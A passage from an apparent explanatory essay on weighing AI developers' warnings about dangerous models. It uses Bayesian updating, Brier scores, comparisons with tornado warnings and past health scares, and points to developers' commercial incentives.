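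She may also be unsure whether the safeguards and the head start achieved anything. If she thinks it equally likely that they worked as hoped or made no difference, the probability of quiet from a dangerous model is 0.45, and her belief should fall to about 31%. Much of the disagreement about a quiet period is about how likely quiet would be if the model were dangerous. Researchers can study this directly by testing the safeguards and counting the flaws that maintainers have repaired.

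Visible harm would change her belief much more than quiet would. After a safeguarded release, the probability of harm is 30% if the model is dangerous and 2% if it is not, so seeing harm would raise her belief that it is dangerous from 50% to about 94%. Before the half-year begins, though, she should expect quiet with a probability of 84% and harm with a probability of 16%. Weighted by those probabilities, the small fall in her belief after quiet and the large rise after harm cancel out, so the difference in size doesn't give the developer an unfair advantage.

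A developer might claim that its safeguards made harm unlikely, whatever the model could do. A quiet period would then have a probability of 0.98 whether or not the model was dangerous, so the researcher's belief should stay at 50%. The developer therefore can't also cite the quiet period as proof that its original warning was right.

Longer periods of quiet provide more evidence. If each half-year were an independent test, two quiet years after a safeguarded release would lower the belief to about 21%. In practice the drop should be smaller, because safeguards that stopped attackers in one half-year will probably stop many of them in the next. The release of an open equivalent such as GLM-5.3 is closer to a new test.

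### Warnings that can be scored

Researchers can't do this calculation properly if they don't know what the warning predicted. A warning without a deadline, such as OpenAI's in 2019, can also reduce trust in its author, because readers supply their own deadline and many will decide the warning has failed once that deadline passes.

A warning is more likely to keep its credibility through a quiet period if it states a probability, a date and what would count against it. For example, a developer might say there is a 10% chance that, within a year of the model's release, a government will blame it for an attack costing over $1 billion. If the year passes without such an attack, the developer will have been right about what would probably happen. The same quiet year would count much more against a rival who had put the chance at 90%.

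The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, measures this difference:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. After a quiet year, the developer in the example scores 0.01 and the rival 0.81. If the attack happens, the scores are reversed.

The score on a single forecast proves little, since a careless forecaster can be lucky. The developer's 10% estimate is credible only if about one in ten such warnings comes true. Even if a forecaster's 10% estimates were exactly right, there would be about a 12% chance that none of 20 independent warnings came true.

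AI warnings should also state the conditions of release. A developer could give one probability of harm for a release with safeguards and another for a release without them. People can then score only the forecast for the release that takes place, and they won't mistake the result for a test of the other forecast. Without separate forecasts, a developer whose warning doesn't come true can always say that its precautions worked.

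Students in the salting game made better decisions when they saw the chance of frost, which supports giving people probabilities. PrepareCenter recommends the same for hazard warnings. It also advises warners to define a false alarm, explain why false alarms and near misses occur, and tell the public what is still unknown. OpenAI did some of this in its November 2019 report on GPT-2, but readers could have judged more easily how wrong the company had been if it had given a numerical estimate of the threat in February.

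### Where the comparison with weather fails

Tornado forecasters issue enough warnings for researchers to calculate a false-alarm ratio for a single county, but there have been only a handful of prominent warnings about withheld AI systems since 2019. Even if half of all such warnings were right, three independent ones would all be wrong one time in eight. The warnings have also been about very different systems.

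With so few cases, people also have fewer chances to learn from repetition. Students in the salting game found out each night whether the advice had been right, but people wait months or years to learn the outcome of an AI warning, if they ever do. The false-alarm effect could therefore be weaker than in the laboratory. A single memorable case could also count for too much, as GPT-2 did in some comparisons made in 2026.

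Unlike a weather warning, an AI warning can change the danger it describes. Anthropic's announcement led maintainers to repair software and may have encouraged competitors to build similar models. Checking an AI warning against what happened is therefore harder than checking whether a tornado touched down.

The other major difference is that an AI developer, unlike the National Weather Service, sells the product it warns about. A company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model's skill. When the company later wants to sell the model, it has a reason to present the remaining danger as manageable.

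Warnings about other technologies are a closer comparison in this respect. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, about subjects such as fluoridation, the pesticide DDT and birth control pills. He looked for early signs that could help people tell true warnings from false ones, including who first raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had, and how the media covered it. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he chose cases a generation old because later knowledge had made them easier to judge. Motives need to be judged differently for AI, because an AI developer may gain from saying its product is dangerous, while a pesticide maker has an obvious reason to deny it.

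Bayes' rule can take this bias into account. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the developer would issue a warning 80% of the time when its model was dangerous and 40% of the time when it was not, a warning should raise her estimate to only 33%. If an independent tester was just as likely to warn about a dangerous model but would warn about a harmless one only 5% of the time, the tester's warning should raise her estimate to 80%. These numbers are invented too, but an independent tester's warning will usually be better evidence than a developer's, although a developer's warning deserves more weight if the company gives up a lot of revenue by withholding the model.
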